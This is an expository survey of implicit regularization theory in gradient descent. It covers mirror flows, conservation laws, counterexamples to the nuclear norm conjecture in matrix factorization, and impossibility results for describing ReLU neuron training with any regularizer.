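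The theory alone hardly restricts what an implicit regularizer can be, since any smooth, strictly convex function that is steep enough at the edge of its domain qualifies. The converse is hard to use in practice, though, because Nash's theorem doesn't give a convenient formula for the parametrization. That parametrization also commutes only on the surface that training can reach. Li and colleagues left open whether a smooth, full-rank parametrization can commute on an open region without reducing, after a linear change of coordinates, to separate parameters for each coefficient.

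### Why matrix factorization does not commute

In the factorization W = UUᵀ, where U is a single column (a, b), the top-left entry of W is a², with gradient (2a, 0), and the off-diagonal entry is ab, with gradient (b, a). The Lie bracket of these gradients is (−2b, 2a), which is not zero. Moving in that direction changes ab at the rate 2a² − 2b², so even the weaker necessary condition fails whenever a and b differ in magnitude.

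Starting from U = (1, 0), two moves along these gradients can end at (2.5, 1.5) in one order and at (2.5, 0.75) in the other. Any mirror flow would take both runs to the same matrix, because the accumulated gradient is the same in both, so no mirror flow can describe them. Li and colleagues prove that for symmetric factorizations with any number of columns, there is a start and a loss for which no potential describes the flow.

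The diagonal entries of UUᵀ commute because each depends on a different row of U. If the training data involve only these entries, or only measurement matrices that commute, the argument for a potential holds. "Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization" (2017) analysed this commuting case and conjectured that the nuclear norm is also minimized in the general case. Matrix completion falls outside the commuting case when the revealed entries include a diagonal entry and an off-diagonal entry from the same row.

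### Conservation laws and balancedness

A conservation law is a function of the parameters that stays constant along gradient flow for every initialization and data set. *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow* (Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré, 2023) gave this definition and a method for counting a model's independent conservation laws. Its simplest example is the network uvx, with parameters u and v. If g is the derivative of the loss with respect to uv, then du/dt = −vg and dv/dt = −ug. The quantity u² − v² is therefore conserved, because its rate of change is −2uvg + 2uvg = 0.

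For linear networks with layers W₁, W₂ and so on, the matrix W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ is constant, as is the corresponding matrix for every other pair of adjacent layers. In a ReLU network only the diagonal entries are constant. They are the differences between squared outgoing and incoming weights described earlier, one for each hidden unit. *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* (2018) describes such layers in its subtitle as "automatically balanced". A network is balanced when these constants are zero. Finite steps preserve the constants only approximately.

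Because conservation laws rarely fix the endpoint, Marcotte and colleagues call them a "weak" form of implicit bias, but in small models they can complete the description. In the example w = uv, let λ be the constant value of u² − v². Then u² + v² = √(λ² + 4w²), and

dw/dt = −√(λ² + 4w²)·L′(w).

The separate values of u and v no longer appear. The points (1, 1) and (2, ½), which conflicted before, have different values of λ, so they cannot lie on paths from the same start.

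### When a network's flow fits into fewer variables

Marcotte, Peyré and Gribonval (2025), in *Intrinsic Training Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, ask when this works for larger models. Let z be a list of quantities that determine the network's outputs, such as the entries of a product of weight matrices. By the chain rule, dz/dt = −M∇f(z), where f is the loss as a function of z and M generally depends on all the weights. The dynamics are intrinsic if, for a given initialization, M is a function of z alone and that function is the same for every loss.

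For ReLU networks of any depth, z consists of products of weights along paths through the network. If no weight starts at zero, z and the conservation laws determine all the weights near the start, so the dynamics are intrinsic. The result is local because the expression for the loss in terms of z changes when a hidden unit switches on or off for a training example. Using z also removes only one free variable per hidden unit. A network with 100 inputs, 50 hidden units, one output and no biases has 5,050 weights, and its z has 5,000 entries.

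Linear networks allow a much larger reduction, to the product matrix Z = UVᵀ, but Z and the conservation laws together often don't determine the weights. When U and V are 2-by-2 matrices, they hold eight weights. Z fixes four numbers and the three independent conservation laws fix three more, which leaves one undetermined. Nguyen and Montúfar (2026) write out these laws in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* and use the example to correct a common analogy with physics, where each continuous symmetry yields a conserved quantity. Four independent kinds of change to U and V leave Z unchanged, but one of them, rotating the hidden units, yields no conservation law.

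Whether the missing number matters depends on the start. M depends on the factors only through UUᵀ and VVᵀ, and rotating the hidden units changes neither. If UᵀU − VᵀV starts as a multiple λ of the identity, the rotation accounts for everything that the laws leave free, and the dynamics of Z are intrinsic. In the balanced case λ = 0 they are

dZ/dt = −√(ZZᵀ)·∇f(Z) − ∇f(Z)·√(ZᵀZ).

Marcotte and colleagues showed that these are the only initializations that work when the hidden layer is no wider than the larger of the input and output dimensions and both factors have full rank. Their proof requires M to be the same function of Z even for losses that are only piecewise smooth.

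Earlier work left the case of wider networks open. *When Parameter Gradient Flows Close in Representation Space* (Tao, 2026) settled it for factors of full row rank, using only smooth losses. Two special families of initializations give intrinsic dynamics. Unless the network has a single input and a single output, an initialization drawn at random from any probability density belongs to neither family with probability one.

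These negative results concern exact dynamics for all losses at once. Tao notes that they do not rule out a good approximation, or a simpler description for one particular loss. A small random initialization is nearly balanced, so the balanced equation may approximate the training path from it, but the theorems do not bound the error.

### Intrinsic dynamics without a potential

Even when M depends only on z, its inverse may not be the Hessian of any function. Third derivatives do not depend on the order of differentiation, so a matrix H(w) can be a Hessian only if

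∂Hᵢⱼ/∂wₖ = ∂Hᵢₖ/∂wⱼ for all i, j and k.

In one dimension the condition always holds, and integrating twice gives the potential. In two dimensions it can fail. Azulay and colleagues give the example H(w) = I + wwᵀ, where I is the identity. Its top-left entry, 1 + w₁², does not change with w₂, but its off-diagonal entry, w₁w₂, changes with w₁ at the rate w₂. *Mirrorless Mirror Descent* (2020) notes that one matrix-valued model fails the condition and therefore has no potential, so the standard theorem does not describe its implicit bias.

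A fully connected linear network with one output fails the test too. Its coefficient vector is β = Ww, where W holds the first layer's weights and w the second's. From a balanced start, β obeys

dβ/dt = −(‖β‖·I + ββᵀ/‖β‖)∇L(β),

which involves only β but is not mirror flow. Azulay and colleagues found a way round this. Multiplying the inverse of the matrix in brackets by ‖β‖^(1/2) turns it into the Hessian of F(β) = (2/3)‖β‖^(3/2). The factor changes the speed along the path but not the path itself, so the endpoint is the zero-loss point with the least Bregman divergence from the start, measured with F. Their derivation assumed that training converges to zero loss. Vega, Molinari and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization by Reparametrization*, proved convergence for convex losses from any balanced start whose loss is lower than at β = 0.

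Starting from β = (1, 0), the fully connected network ends near (2.31, 1.35) on the line w₁ + 2·w₂ = 5, while gradient descent directly on the coefficients ends at (1.8, 1.6) from the same starting point. As the starting point shrinks to zero, the fully connected network approaches the least-ℓ2 solution (1, 2), while the diagonal network approaches (0, 2.5), even though both can represent the same linear functions.

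A flow can therefore have an exact regularizer without being a mirror flow. For matrix factorization, the lack of a potential rules out the standard proof of the nuclear norm conjecture. It does not refute the conjecture itself, which concerns only the flow's endpoints as the initialization shrinks to zero.

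## Can gradient descent drive every norm to infinity?

Razin and Cohen proved in 2020 that gradient flow can drive every norm and quasi-norm of the learned matrix to infinity. This happens on a 2-by-2 matrix completion problem, from half of all random starts, as the loss approaches zero. The proof bears on a dispute between the conjecture that matrix factorization minimizes the nuclear norm and the conjecture that no norm describes what it does.

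### The evidence for the nuclear norm

Gunasekar and colleagues stated their 2017 conjecture for matrices X = UUᵀ, which are positive semidefinite (symmetric with no negative eigenvalues). The nuclear norm of such a matrix is its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries. Each training example gives the inner product of X with a known symmetric measurement matrix Aᵢ. Training starts from α times any fixed full-rank matrix. The conjecture is that, in the double limit described earlier, training reaches a matrix with the smallest nuclear norm among all positive semidefinite matrices that fit the data.

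They proved this for measurement matrices that commute and a start at α times the identity. Gradient flow then has the explicit solution X = α·exp(2S), where S is a combination of the Aᵢ. If s is an eigenvalue of S, the corresponding eigenvalue of X is α·exp(2s). As α shrinks, this stays positive and finite only if s is close to ½log(1/α). The rescaled matrix N = 2S/log(1/α) therefore tends to have eigenvalue 1 in every direction where X is nonzero, and at most 1 in the others. For any other matrix X′ that fits the data, in the limit,

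tr X′ ≥ ⟨N, X′⟩ = ⟨N, X⟩ = tr X.

The middle equality holds because N is a combination of the Aᵢ, and X and X′ have the same inner product with each Aᵢ.

When the measurements don't commute, the formula for X fails because the order of the updates matters. By moving back and forth between measurement directions, a path could in principle reach almost any positive semidefinite matrix. Gunasekar and colleagues argued that this would require extremely jagged changes in the training errors, which they did not expect gradient flow to produce. They relied on experiments for the general case.

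One experiment was a grid search over symmetric 3-by-3 completion problems with four revealed entries. It covered 15 patterns of revealed positions and 10,000 combinations of values for each, excluding those with no positive semidefinite completion. With small initial values, most solutions had nearly the minimum nuclear norm, and numerical error could explain even the largest deviation. Another experiment used about 100,000 film ratings from the MovieLens data set. Gradient descent on the factorization reached a nuclear norm of 8,876, about 6 percent above the minimum of 8,391, while gradient descent directly on the matrix entries reached 20,912. Some of the simulated problems also gave norms visibly above the minimum. The researchers thought that the initial values might not have been small enough or that the numerical approximation might have caused the gap, but they also allowed for "a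 weakening of the conjecture".

### The evidence against it

In *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, Arora, Cohen and colleagues (2019) first extended the proof for commuting measurement matrices from products of two matrices to products of any number. The solution again had the least nuclear norm. This ruled out the natural guess that deeper factorizations minimize Schatten-p quasi-norms with smaller and smaller p.

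In one example with commuting measurements, training ends at a diagonal matrix whose first two diagonal entries are 1 and the rest 0. Adding a number ε between 0 and 1 to the two off-diagonal positions of the top-left 2-by-2 block leaves all the measurements unchanged. The two nonzero eigenvalues become 1 + ε and 1 − ε, so the nuclear norm stays at 2, but every Schatten-p quasi-norm with p below 1 gets smaller. At every depth, training still ends at the diagonal matrix rather than at one with a smaller quasi-norm.

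In their experiments, depth changed the solution, which should not happen in general if gradient descent minimizes the nuclear norm at every depth. They completed random 100-by-100 matrices of rank 5 and rank 10 and compared the results with the minimum-nuclear-norm solution. All the methods recovered the same matrix when many entries were revealed. When few were revealed, factorizations of two and three layers found solutions that were closer to low rank but had a larger nuclear norm, and the effect was stronger with three layers. They argued that the gaps in the 2017 experiments had the same cause, since those gaps also appeared when there were too few measurements to recover the matrix.

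Arora and colleagues therefore suspected that no single norm or quasi-norm could describe the implicit regularization. Razin and Cohen made this precise by conjecturing that, for every norm or quasi-norm, there is a set of revealed entries for which gradient descent may not reach a solution of least norm, even with small steps and a small initialization.

### Where low norm and low rank conflict

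The problem that Razin and Cohen analysed is the one introduced earlier, with w₁₂ = w₂₁ = 1, w₂₂ = 0 and w₁₁ hidden. Since all its solutions have rank 2, they compared them by effective rank, which measures how evenly the total size of a matrix is spread over its singular values. One divides each singular value by the sum of them all to get proportions ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on, and computes

effective rank = exp(−Σ ρᵢ ln ρᵢ).

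The exponent is the entropy of the proportions. If k singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is k. At w₁₁ = 0, both singular values are 1, both proportions are ½, and the entropy is ln 2, so the effective rank is 2. At w₁₁ = 10, the proportions are about 0.990 and 0.010, the entropy is about 0.055, and the effective rank is 1.06.

| w₁₁ | Singular values | Nuclear norm | Schatten-½ quasi-norm | Effective rank |
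|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.62 and 0.62 | 2.24 | 4.24 | 1.80 |
| 10 | 10.10 and 0.10 | 10.2 | 12.2 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 100.01 and 0.01 | 100.0 | 102.0 | 1.001 |

Even the Schatten-½ quasi-norm, which usually favours low rank, is smallest at w₁₁ = 0. Because the determinant is −1, the two singular values are σ and 1/σ, and σᵖ + σ⁻ᵖ is smallest at σ = 1 for every positive p. The effective rank behaves differently because it depends only on the ratio of the singular values. The path of w₁₁ during training therefore shows whether training favours a low norm or a low effective rank.

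### Why the hidden entry has to grow

The argument assumes gradient flow on a factorization with two or more layers, from a balanced start. A singular value σ of the product matrix then changes at a rate proportional to σ^(2−2/L), where L is the number of layers. With two layers, training therefore multiplies σ by an exponential factor, so a positive σ can shrink but never reach zero in finite time. With more layers, it also cannot reach zero in finite time. The determinant could change sign only if a singular value reached zero, so it keeps its initial sign.

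Now suppose that the determinant starts positive. Every matrix that fits the data has determinant −1, so training can never arrive at one. It can still lower the loss, provided that

w₁₁·w₂₂ > w₁₂·w₂₁

holds throughout. As w₂₂ approaches 0 and the product on the right approaches 1, this forces w₁₁ to grow. At a loss of 0.0001, for example, w₂₂ can be at most 0.0142 in size and w₁₂·w₂₁ must be at least 0.98, so the size of w₁₁ must exceed 69. In general it has to be at least about 1/√(2ℓ) when the loss ℓ is small.

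Razin and Cohen's main theorem turns this into bounds that hold at every moment of training. For any norm or quasi-norm, there are positive constants a and b such that

‖W‖ ≥ a/√ℓ − b.

For the nuclear norm, a is about 0.71 and b is 8. The effective rank is at most 1 + 10√ℓ, and the distance to the nearest rank-one matrix is at most 4.3√ℓ. At a loss of 0.0001, the nuclear norm is above 62 and the effective rank is at most 1.1. If the loss goes to zero, every norm goes to infinity while the effective rank tends to its lower bound of 1.

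This goes beyond the second conjecture, which required only that for each norm there be some data set on which gradient descent fails to minimize it. But norms diverge at different speeds. A norm that gives w₁₁ a weight of one millionth also goes to infinity, but a hidden entry of 70 adds only 0.00007 to it.

A random starting matrix whose entries are independent and each as likely to be positive as negative has a positive determinant half the time, because flipping the signs in one row gives an equally likely matrix whose determinant has the opposite sign. The same is true for a product of such matrices. Multiplying the start by a small α does not change the sign, so starting closer to zero does not avoid the problem.

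### Does the loss actually reach zero?

The norms go to infinity only if training keeps lowering the loss all the way to zero. Razin and Cohen proved that it does so for two layers when the product starts at α times the identity, with α no larger than 1. From this start the off-diagonal entries stay equal to each other. If b is their common value, the hidden entry obeys

dw₁₁/dt = 2b(1 − b).

w₁₁ keeps growing because b stays between 0 and 1, but the growth becomes very slow. Once w₁₁ is large, 1 − b is about 1/w₁₁², so w₁₁ grows roughly like the cube root of 6t. It takes about 170 units of time to reach 10 and about 170,000 to reach 100. Although w₁₁ diverges, its value may still be modest at the end of a run of ordinary length.

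For other depths and starts, Razin and Cohen showed only by experiment that the loss falls towards zero. This is not guaranteed, because a conserved determinant sign can also prevent training from succeeding. If every entry of an invertible square matrix is observed, training from a balanced start can never reach that matrix when the starting determinant has the wrong sign. *Global Convergence of Four-Layer Matrix Factorization under Random Initialization* (2025) proves that, for targets whose singular values are all equal, training with real-valued weights from a balanced Gaussian start keeps the loss above a fixed positive level with probability at least one half. In the 2-by-2 completion problem, training can still lower the loss despite the wrong sign, because the unobserved entry can go to infinity.

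### The other half of the starts

The theorem does not cover initializations whose product has a negative determinant, and some of these lead to the solution that the nuclear norm conjecture predicts. Let P be the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). Start W₁ at √α times the identity and W₂ at √α times P. This start is balanced, and its product αP has determinant −α². By symmetry, the product keeps the form σP, where dσ/dt = 2σ(1 − σ). It therefore converges to P, which has w₁₁ = 0 and a nuclear norm of 2, the smallest possible.

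On the same data, gradient descent can reach the least nuclear norm from one start and diverge to infinity from another, however small α is. This refutes any guarantee that applies to all small starts, the kind Arora and colleagues had doubted. It doesn't show that training usually avoids small norms. A regularizer that depends on the direction of the start as well as the architecture might still exist, but it couldn't be a norm of the product matrix, because no norm is smallest at infinity.

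### Finite steps and larger matrices

Razin and Cohen also ran gradient descent with small steps on factorizations of two, three and four layers, redrawing the random start until its determinant was positive. They stopped each run when the loss fell below 0.0001 or after five million steps. The hidden entry grew as the loss fell. Runs with the same number of layers first followed the same curve, then left it at different points, after which the growth weakened. Runs with three or four layers followed their curves much further than runs with two.

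A NeurIPS reviewer of Razin and Cohen's paper pointed out that all the two-layer runs and some of the deeper ones seemed to level off at finite values. The theory partly explains this. Gradient descent with finite steps does not preserve balancedness exactly, so the determinant may eventually reach zero and change sign. When the theorem is extended to slightly unbalanced starts, the bounds hold for a limited period, unless the norm becomes large first. If δ is the initial imbalance, this period grows as a power of log(1/δ) with two layers and as a power of 1/δ with three or more. Two layers therefore need an exponentially smaller imbalance for a comparable guarantee, which fits the difference between the curves.

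The same reviewer wanted tests on matrices that differed more from the 2-by-2 example. Razin and Cohen's extended version includes larger matrices, but each contains the original problem as a block, the rest is an identity, and only one entry is hidden. In a 10-by-10 version, the lowest rank that training can approach is 9. These runs show that the effect can occur at any size, but they give little evidence of how often it would occur in a typical problem, where many entries are hidden and the true matrix has low rank. Another reviewer lowered the paper's score because the constants in the bounds depend on the dimension and it was unclear why the loss should reach zero for larger matrices.

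Some reviewers also objected that the paper made broad claims about deep learning when its analysis concerned linear networks. The objection is fair for ReLU networks, because the proof does not apply to them. But the hope described at the start was that every architecture would have its own norm, so one architecture without such a norm is enough to refute it.

Hou, Sra and Yurtsever (2025) found in *Implicit Bias in Matrix Factorization and its Explicit Realization* that the preference for approximately low-rank solutions persists when the factors grow without bound. The factors tend to line up with a few directions as they grow, so the direction of the weights can carry useful structure even when their size has no limit. This is a reason to study solutions that diverge, despite the objection that they are of little practical interest.

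### Counterexamples with finite solutions

In the modified 2-by-2 problem, a small nonzero ε replaces the revealed 0. With ε = 0.01, a path with a positive determinant can fit the data with a finite matrix, but only if w₁₁ is at least 100. At w₁₁ = 100 the matrix has rank one and a nuclear norm of about 100, whereas the smallest nuclear norm of any solution is 2, at w₁₁ = 0.01. More generally, Razin and Cohen's bound on the norm is roughly proportional to |w₁₂·w₂₁|/|ε| once the loss is negligible, so the effect fades gradually as ε grows. They also proved that the example works with any nonzero off-diagonal entries and with the hidden entry in any position.

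Razin and Cohen acknowledged that their original example did not formally refute the nuclear norm conjecture, because its endpoints have no finite limit. In their 2020 paper on matrix factorization, Li and colleagues gave a counterexample that meets all the conditions. It is a symmetric 4-by-4 completion problem with a constant R greater than 1. The entry in row 1, column 3 is 1, the entries in row 1, column 4 and row 2, column 3 are R, and their mirror images are the same. All the others are hidden. Two of the solutions are:

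| | Rank-one solution | Least-nuclear-norm solution |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1, R, 1, R | R, 1, 1, R |
| Row 2 | R, R², R, R² | 1, R, R, 1 |
| Row 3 | 1, R, 1, R | 1, R, R, 1 |
| Row 4 | R, R², R, R² | R, 1, 1, R |
| Rank | 1 | 2 |
| Nuclear norm | 2R² + 2 | 4R |
| Nuclear norm for R = 100 | 20,002 | 400 |

As the initialization shrinks to zero, gradient flow ends at the rank-one matrix, whose nuclear norm is 50 times the minimum. Let M be the revealed matrix with zeros in the hidden positions. Near zero, the factor U obeys dU/dt ≈ MU, so its component along the leading eigenvector of M grows fastest. The smaller the initialization, the longer this phase lasts and the more the leading component dominates. In the limit, the flow follows a path of rank-one matrices, which in this problem leads to a matrix that fits the data, so training ends without adding a second component. Li and colleagues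 developed this mechanism into a general account called greedy low-rank learning.

The two counterexamples are closely related. The top-right block of the 4-by-4 matrix contains 1, R, R and a hidden entry. Dividing the block by R turns the known entries into 1/R, 1 and 1, which gives Razin and Cohen's modified problem with ε = 1/R. The 4-by-4 form is a standard way to write a product of two different factors as a single symmetric factorization. The new proof doesn't depend on a coin flip, because it covers every positive semidefinite starting point with a nonzero component along the leading eigenvector. In the original problem, where ε = 0, the two largest eigenvalues of the corresponding matrix M are equal. Neither corresponding component outgrows the other, so the direction of the starting point matters even as its size tends to zero.

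Choosing R = 100 makes the gap in norms large but the limit very hard to reach. Li and colleagues estimate that in a two-layer model the unwanted second component shrinks roughly like α^(1−μ₂/μ₁), where μ₁ and μ₂ are the two largest eigenvalues of M. For R = 100 these are about 100.5 and 99.5, so the exponent is about 0.01. By this estimate, reducing the second component tenfold requires an α about 10¹⁰⁰ times smaller. For R = 2 the exponent is about 0.39, and an α about 360 times smaller is enough. The nuclear norms are then 10 and 8, and this modest gap still contradicts the conjecture. Zhao therefore describes the universal form of the conjecture as false.

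### Cases where the nuclear norm still holds

The proof for commuting measurements still holds at any depth when training starts from a multiple of the identity. The nuclear norm also predicts the right matrix when there are enough suitable measurements that the solution with the smallest nuclear norm is also the one with the lowest rank. Arora and colleagues pointed out that success in such cases doesn't show whether training tends toward low nuclear norm or low rank.

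The solution that training finds can depend on how the revealed entries link the rows and columns. Bai, Zhao and Zhang (2024), in *Connectivity Shapes Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization Models for Matrix Completion*, call a pattern connected if any revealed entry can be reached from any other by moving between revealed entries in the same row or column. A disconnected pattern splits into separate groups. When each group included every entry where its rows and columns cross, training from a small random start consistently found a solution with the least nuclear norm. They also proved that this happens under conditions that closely match the experiments.

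One of their examples is a 3-by-3 matrix with 1 and 2 in the first row, 3 and 4 in the second, and 5 in the bottom-right corner. The 2-by-2 block and the 5 share no row or column, so gradient flow fits them as two independent problems. The learned matrix has the smallest possible nuclear norm, about 10.8, although completions of lower rank exist. Hiding the 4 leaves the block incomplete, and training then minimizes neither the nuclear norm nor the rank. Keeping the 4 and revealing a 6 in the bottom-left corner makes the pattern connected, and training then finds a matrix of the lowest possible rank, 2, but not the smallest nuclear norm. The 2-by-2 problem that underlies both counterexamples is also connected.

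## Can any function of the weights describe training a ReLU neuron?

The matrix counterexamples rule out norms but leave open whether some other function could predict where training ends. For a single ReLU neuron trained with the squared loss, Vardi and Shamir proved that no function of the weights can. Any regularizer R that meets the standard requirement must have the same value at every nonzero weight vector, so minimizing R cannot determine which nonzero solution training reaches. The proof uses only three training examples at a time, and every training run in it ends at a finite point.

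### Strictly increasing activations

A single neuron predicts σ(⟨w, x⟩), where the activation σ is a fixed function of one number. If σ is strictly increasing, only one value of ⟨w, x⟩ gives a particular output. Fitting a label y then means solving the linear equation ⟨w, x⟩ = σ⁻¹(y), so the zero-loss set is flat, as in linear regression. The gradient,

∇L(w) = Σ (σ(⟨w, xᵢ⟩) − yᵢ) σ′(⟨w, xᵢ⟩) xᵢ,

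is still a weighted sum of the inputs. The proof for linear regression therefore carries over, and if gradient flow reaches zero loss, it ends at the zero-loss point nearest to the start.

The leaky ReLU, which outputs z for positive z and a small multiple such as 0.01z for negative z, is strictly increasing, so a label determines ⟨w, x⟩. The ordinary ReLU outputs 0 for every negative z, so a label of 0 only requires ⟨w, x⟩ to be at most 0. Once ⟨w, x⟩ is negative, the slope σ′ is 0 and the example no longer contributes to the gradient. An example with label 0 can therefore change the weights for a while and then stop, and its effect can remain.

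### Three examples and a frozen weight

The counterexample has inputs (3, −1, 0), (4, 2, 0) and (0, γ, γ), with labels 16, 18 and 0, where γ ≥ 0. Fitting the first two labels requires w₁ = 5 and w₂ = −1. Fitting the third requires only that γ(w₂ + w₃) ≤ 0, so every point (5, −1, s) with s ≤ 0 has zero loss for any γ. The zero-loss point with the smallest norm is (5, −1, 0), whose norm is √26 ≈ 5.10.

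Training starts at w = 0. The ReLU has no derivative there, so Vardi and Shamir assign it the value 1. With a value of 0 the weights would never move, and any positive value leads to the same conclusion. The weights first move in the direction

16·(3, −1, 0) + 18·(4, 2, 0) = (120, 20, 0),

so w₂ rises at first, although it has to end at −1. If γ is positive, this makes the neuron's output on the third example positive, while the label is 0. As long as the neuron is active on that example, the third weight obeys

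dw₃/dt = −γ²(w₂ + w₃),

so it falls below zero. Later w₂ turns around and starts to fall as well. When w₂ + w₃ reaches 0, the neuron switches off on the third example. The other two inputs have 0 as their third coordinate, so w₃ never moves again, while w₁ and w₂ go on to 5 and −1.

| γ | Time when the neuron switches off | Final third weight s | Excess over the minimum norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | 0 | none |
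| 1 | 0.170 | −0.041 | 0.003% |
| 2 | 0.138 | −0.111 | 0.02% |
| 5 | 0.086 | −0.209 | 0.08% |

These values come from evaluating the formulas in the proof. The proof establishes that s lies between −0.045 and −0.035 for γ = 1, between −0.12 and −0.10 for γ = 2, and between −0.22 and −0.20 for γ = 5. A larger γ pushes the third weight down harder but also switches the neuron off sooner, and s levels off near −0.23 as γ grows.

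With a leaky ReLU, the third label would require w₂ + w₃ = 0 for any positive γ. The only zero-loss point would then be (5, −1, 1), so the training path would not affect the solution. With the ReLU, the final value of w₃ depends on how large the third example's gradient was and how long it lasted before becoming zero.

### From one ray to a constant regularizer

Suppose some R meets the requirement. Each of the points (5, −1, 0) and (5, −1, −0.209) fits both the data with γ = 0 and the data with γ = 5. Training ends at the first point when γ = 0 and at the second when γ = 5. R must therefore have the same value at both points, and no point on the ray can have a lower value.

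Two symmetries extend the relation between the two endpoints to every nonzero point. Rotating all the inputs rotates the whole path, because the loss depends only on inner products. Multiplying the labels by a positive number c multiplies the path by c, because scaling a ReLU's input by c scales its output by c. So for any nonzero w, R has the same value at w as at the point reached by moving 4.1 percent of ‖w‖ (the ratio of 0.209 to 5.10) in any perpendicular direction. R is no lower anywhere else on the ray from w in that direction.

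It follows that R depends only on the norm of w. A point slightly outside a sphere around the origin is one such perpendicular step away from every point on a circle on the sphere, so R has the same value everywhere on that circle. A chain of intersecting circles like this connects any two points on the sphere, so R is constant on the sphere.

R can't depend on the norm either. Each perpendicular step multiplies the norm by √(1 + 0.041²), or about 1.0008, without changing R, so about 825 steps double the norm and enough steps make it arbitrarily large. R also never decreases as the norm grows, because the ray from w passes through every norm larger than ‖w‖ and R's lowest value on that ray is at w. Since R never decreases and has the same value at arbitrarily large norms, it is constant.

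The value at w = 0 can differ, but zero weights fit the data only when all the labels are 0. The theorem holds for inputs with three or more coordinates, since one can pad the examples with zeros. It doesn't assume that R is continuous, convex or a norm. As in the earlier sigmoid example, letting R depend on the starting point would not help.

### One hidden neuron

Adding a trained output weight v gives the smallest two-layer ReLU network, v·max(0, ⟨w, x⟩). For this network, a regularizer R can capture at least the balancedness described earlier. Training starts at w = 0 and v = ε, so v = ‖w‖ in the limit as ε shrinks to zero. Vardi and Shamir asked whether R could capture anything more.

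For balanced weights, the product u = v·w determines both v and w, and the network computes the same function as a single neuron with weights u. The three examples therefore give the same zero-loss ray for u as before. But u follows a different path because v changes during training, and Vardi and Shamir used simulations to find where it ends. They ran gradient descent with a step size of 0.00001 for γ = 0 and γ = 5, reducing ε from 1 to 0.00001 by factors of ten. Every run reached a loss below 10⁻¹⁵. For γ = 5, the third coordinate of u appeared to approach a negative limit as ε shrank.

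Their theorem assumes that this limit exists and is negative, and that gradient flow reaches zero loss on both data sets for every sufficiently small ε. If so, the same rotations and scalings show that R is constant over all nonzero balanced weights, so the only preference R can encode is for balancedness. The assumption is plausible because, when the weights start out tiny, w first grows in the direction (120, 20, 0). The neuron is therefore active on the third example when the weights become large enough for the error there to matter.

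Replacing the ReLU with a leaky ReLU removes the obstacle again. Vardi notes that Azulay and colleagues derived an explicit regularizer for the leaky version of this network.

A regularizer that describes training for all two-layer ReLU networks must do so for those with one hidden neuron, so under the assumption it cannot simply be a norm or a measure of sparsity. A regularizer may still exist for a particular wider network initialized at random, or for data that meet some condition.

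### At most twice the minimum norm

Vardi and Shamir proved the factor-of-2 result mentioned earlier for a single neuron with any non-decreasing activation. If gradient flow converges to zero loss, it ends at most twice as far from its starting point as the nearest zero-loss point is.

The proof is short. Let w* be the zero-loss point nearest to the start, and write aᵢ = ⟨w, xᵢ⟩ and bᵢ = ⟨w*, xᵢ⟩. Since σ(bᵢ) = yᵢ, gradient flow gives

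d/dt ½‖w − w*‖² = −Σ (σ(aᵢ) − σ(bᵢ)) σ′(aᵢ) (aᵢ − bᵢ).

Because σ never decreases, the first and last factors in each term cannot have opposite signs, and the slope between them cannot be negative. The distance from w to w* therefore never grows, and the endpoint is no farther from w* than the start was. By the triangle inequality,

‖w(∞) − w(0)‖ ≤ ‖w(∞) − w*‖ + ‖w* − w(0)‖ ≤ 2‖w* − w(0)‖.

If training starts from zero, the norm of the final weights can be exactly twice the minimum only if training ends at 2w*. The outputs at 2w* are double those at w*, so 2w* fits the data only if every label is 0. If any label is positive, the final norm is therefore less than twice the minimum.

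In the three-example problem the solution is much closer to the minimum than this, with a norm less than 0.1 percent above it for γ = 1, 2 and 5. The impossibility proof still works because any difference between the endpoints, however small, forces R to be equal at two points, and repeated steps extend this equality to every norm. The theorem therefore rules out an exact description by R but not a close one. The predictions still differ, for example on the input (0, 0, −1), where the minimum-norm neuron outputs 0 and the neuron trained with γ = 5 outputs about 0.21.

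### Orthogonal inputs

The three-example problem depends on overlap between the inputs. Fitting the first two examples switches the neuron on and then off for the third. When the inputs are orthogonal, a step that fits one example leaves ⟨w, x⟩ unchanged for all the others. *Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks for square loss* (Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion, 2022) proves that, for orthogonal inputs, gradient flow on a two-layer ReLU network can find the minimum norm exactly.

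Their theorem requires every label to be nonzero and the sum of squares of the positive labels to differ from that of the negative labels. The hidden weights start as random Gaussian values times a small α, and each output weight starts with an absolute value equal to the norm of its hidden weight vector. For small enough α, training reaches zero loss. As α goes to zero, the trained weights approach a setting whose overall Euclidean norm is the smallest among those with zero loss.

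The proof follows the neurons through training. While the weights are tiny, the neurons turn much faster than they grow. Those with a positive output weight that start active on all the positively labelled inputs turn towards the label-weighted sum of these inputs. A matching group turns in the direction that fits the negative labels. If the positive labels have the larger sum of squares, the first group then grows until it fits them. Training stalls near a saddle point, where the gradient vanishes but the loss is not at a minimum, until the second group is large enough to fit the negative labels. The time needed to get close to a solution grows like log(1/α), and the loss then falls exponentially.

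The final network is equivalent to one with two hidden neurons, the same number that the minimum norm requires. The result also applies to predictors, because the smallest value of half the sum of squared weights equals the smallest variation norm among functions that fit the data. For a balanced network with no redundant neurons, the variation norm is the sum, over hidden neurons, of the absolute value of the neuron's output weight times the norm of its input weights.

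In one experiment, the data were two points, with label −1 at x = −0.5 and label 1 at x = 2. A second input coordinate, always equal to 1, served as a bias and made the inputs orthogonal. A straight line fits both points, but a network with 60 hidden neurons learned a function with two kinks. This function has a smaller variation norm than the line, so preferring small norms does not necessarily produce the function that looks simplest.

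The theorem requires at least one neuron in each of the two groups at the start. With 20 orthogonal, positively labelled inputs, a randomly chosen neuron has a 1 in 2²¹ (about one in two million) chance of having a positive output weight and being active on all of them. The required width therefore grows exponentially with the number of examples, and the required α shrinks exponentially. The condition on the groups is both necessary and sufficient. Boursier and colleagues expected that training with fewer neurons would still reach zero loss, but not the minimum norm.

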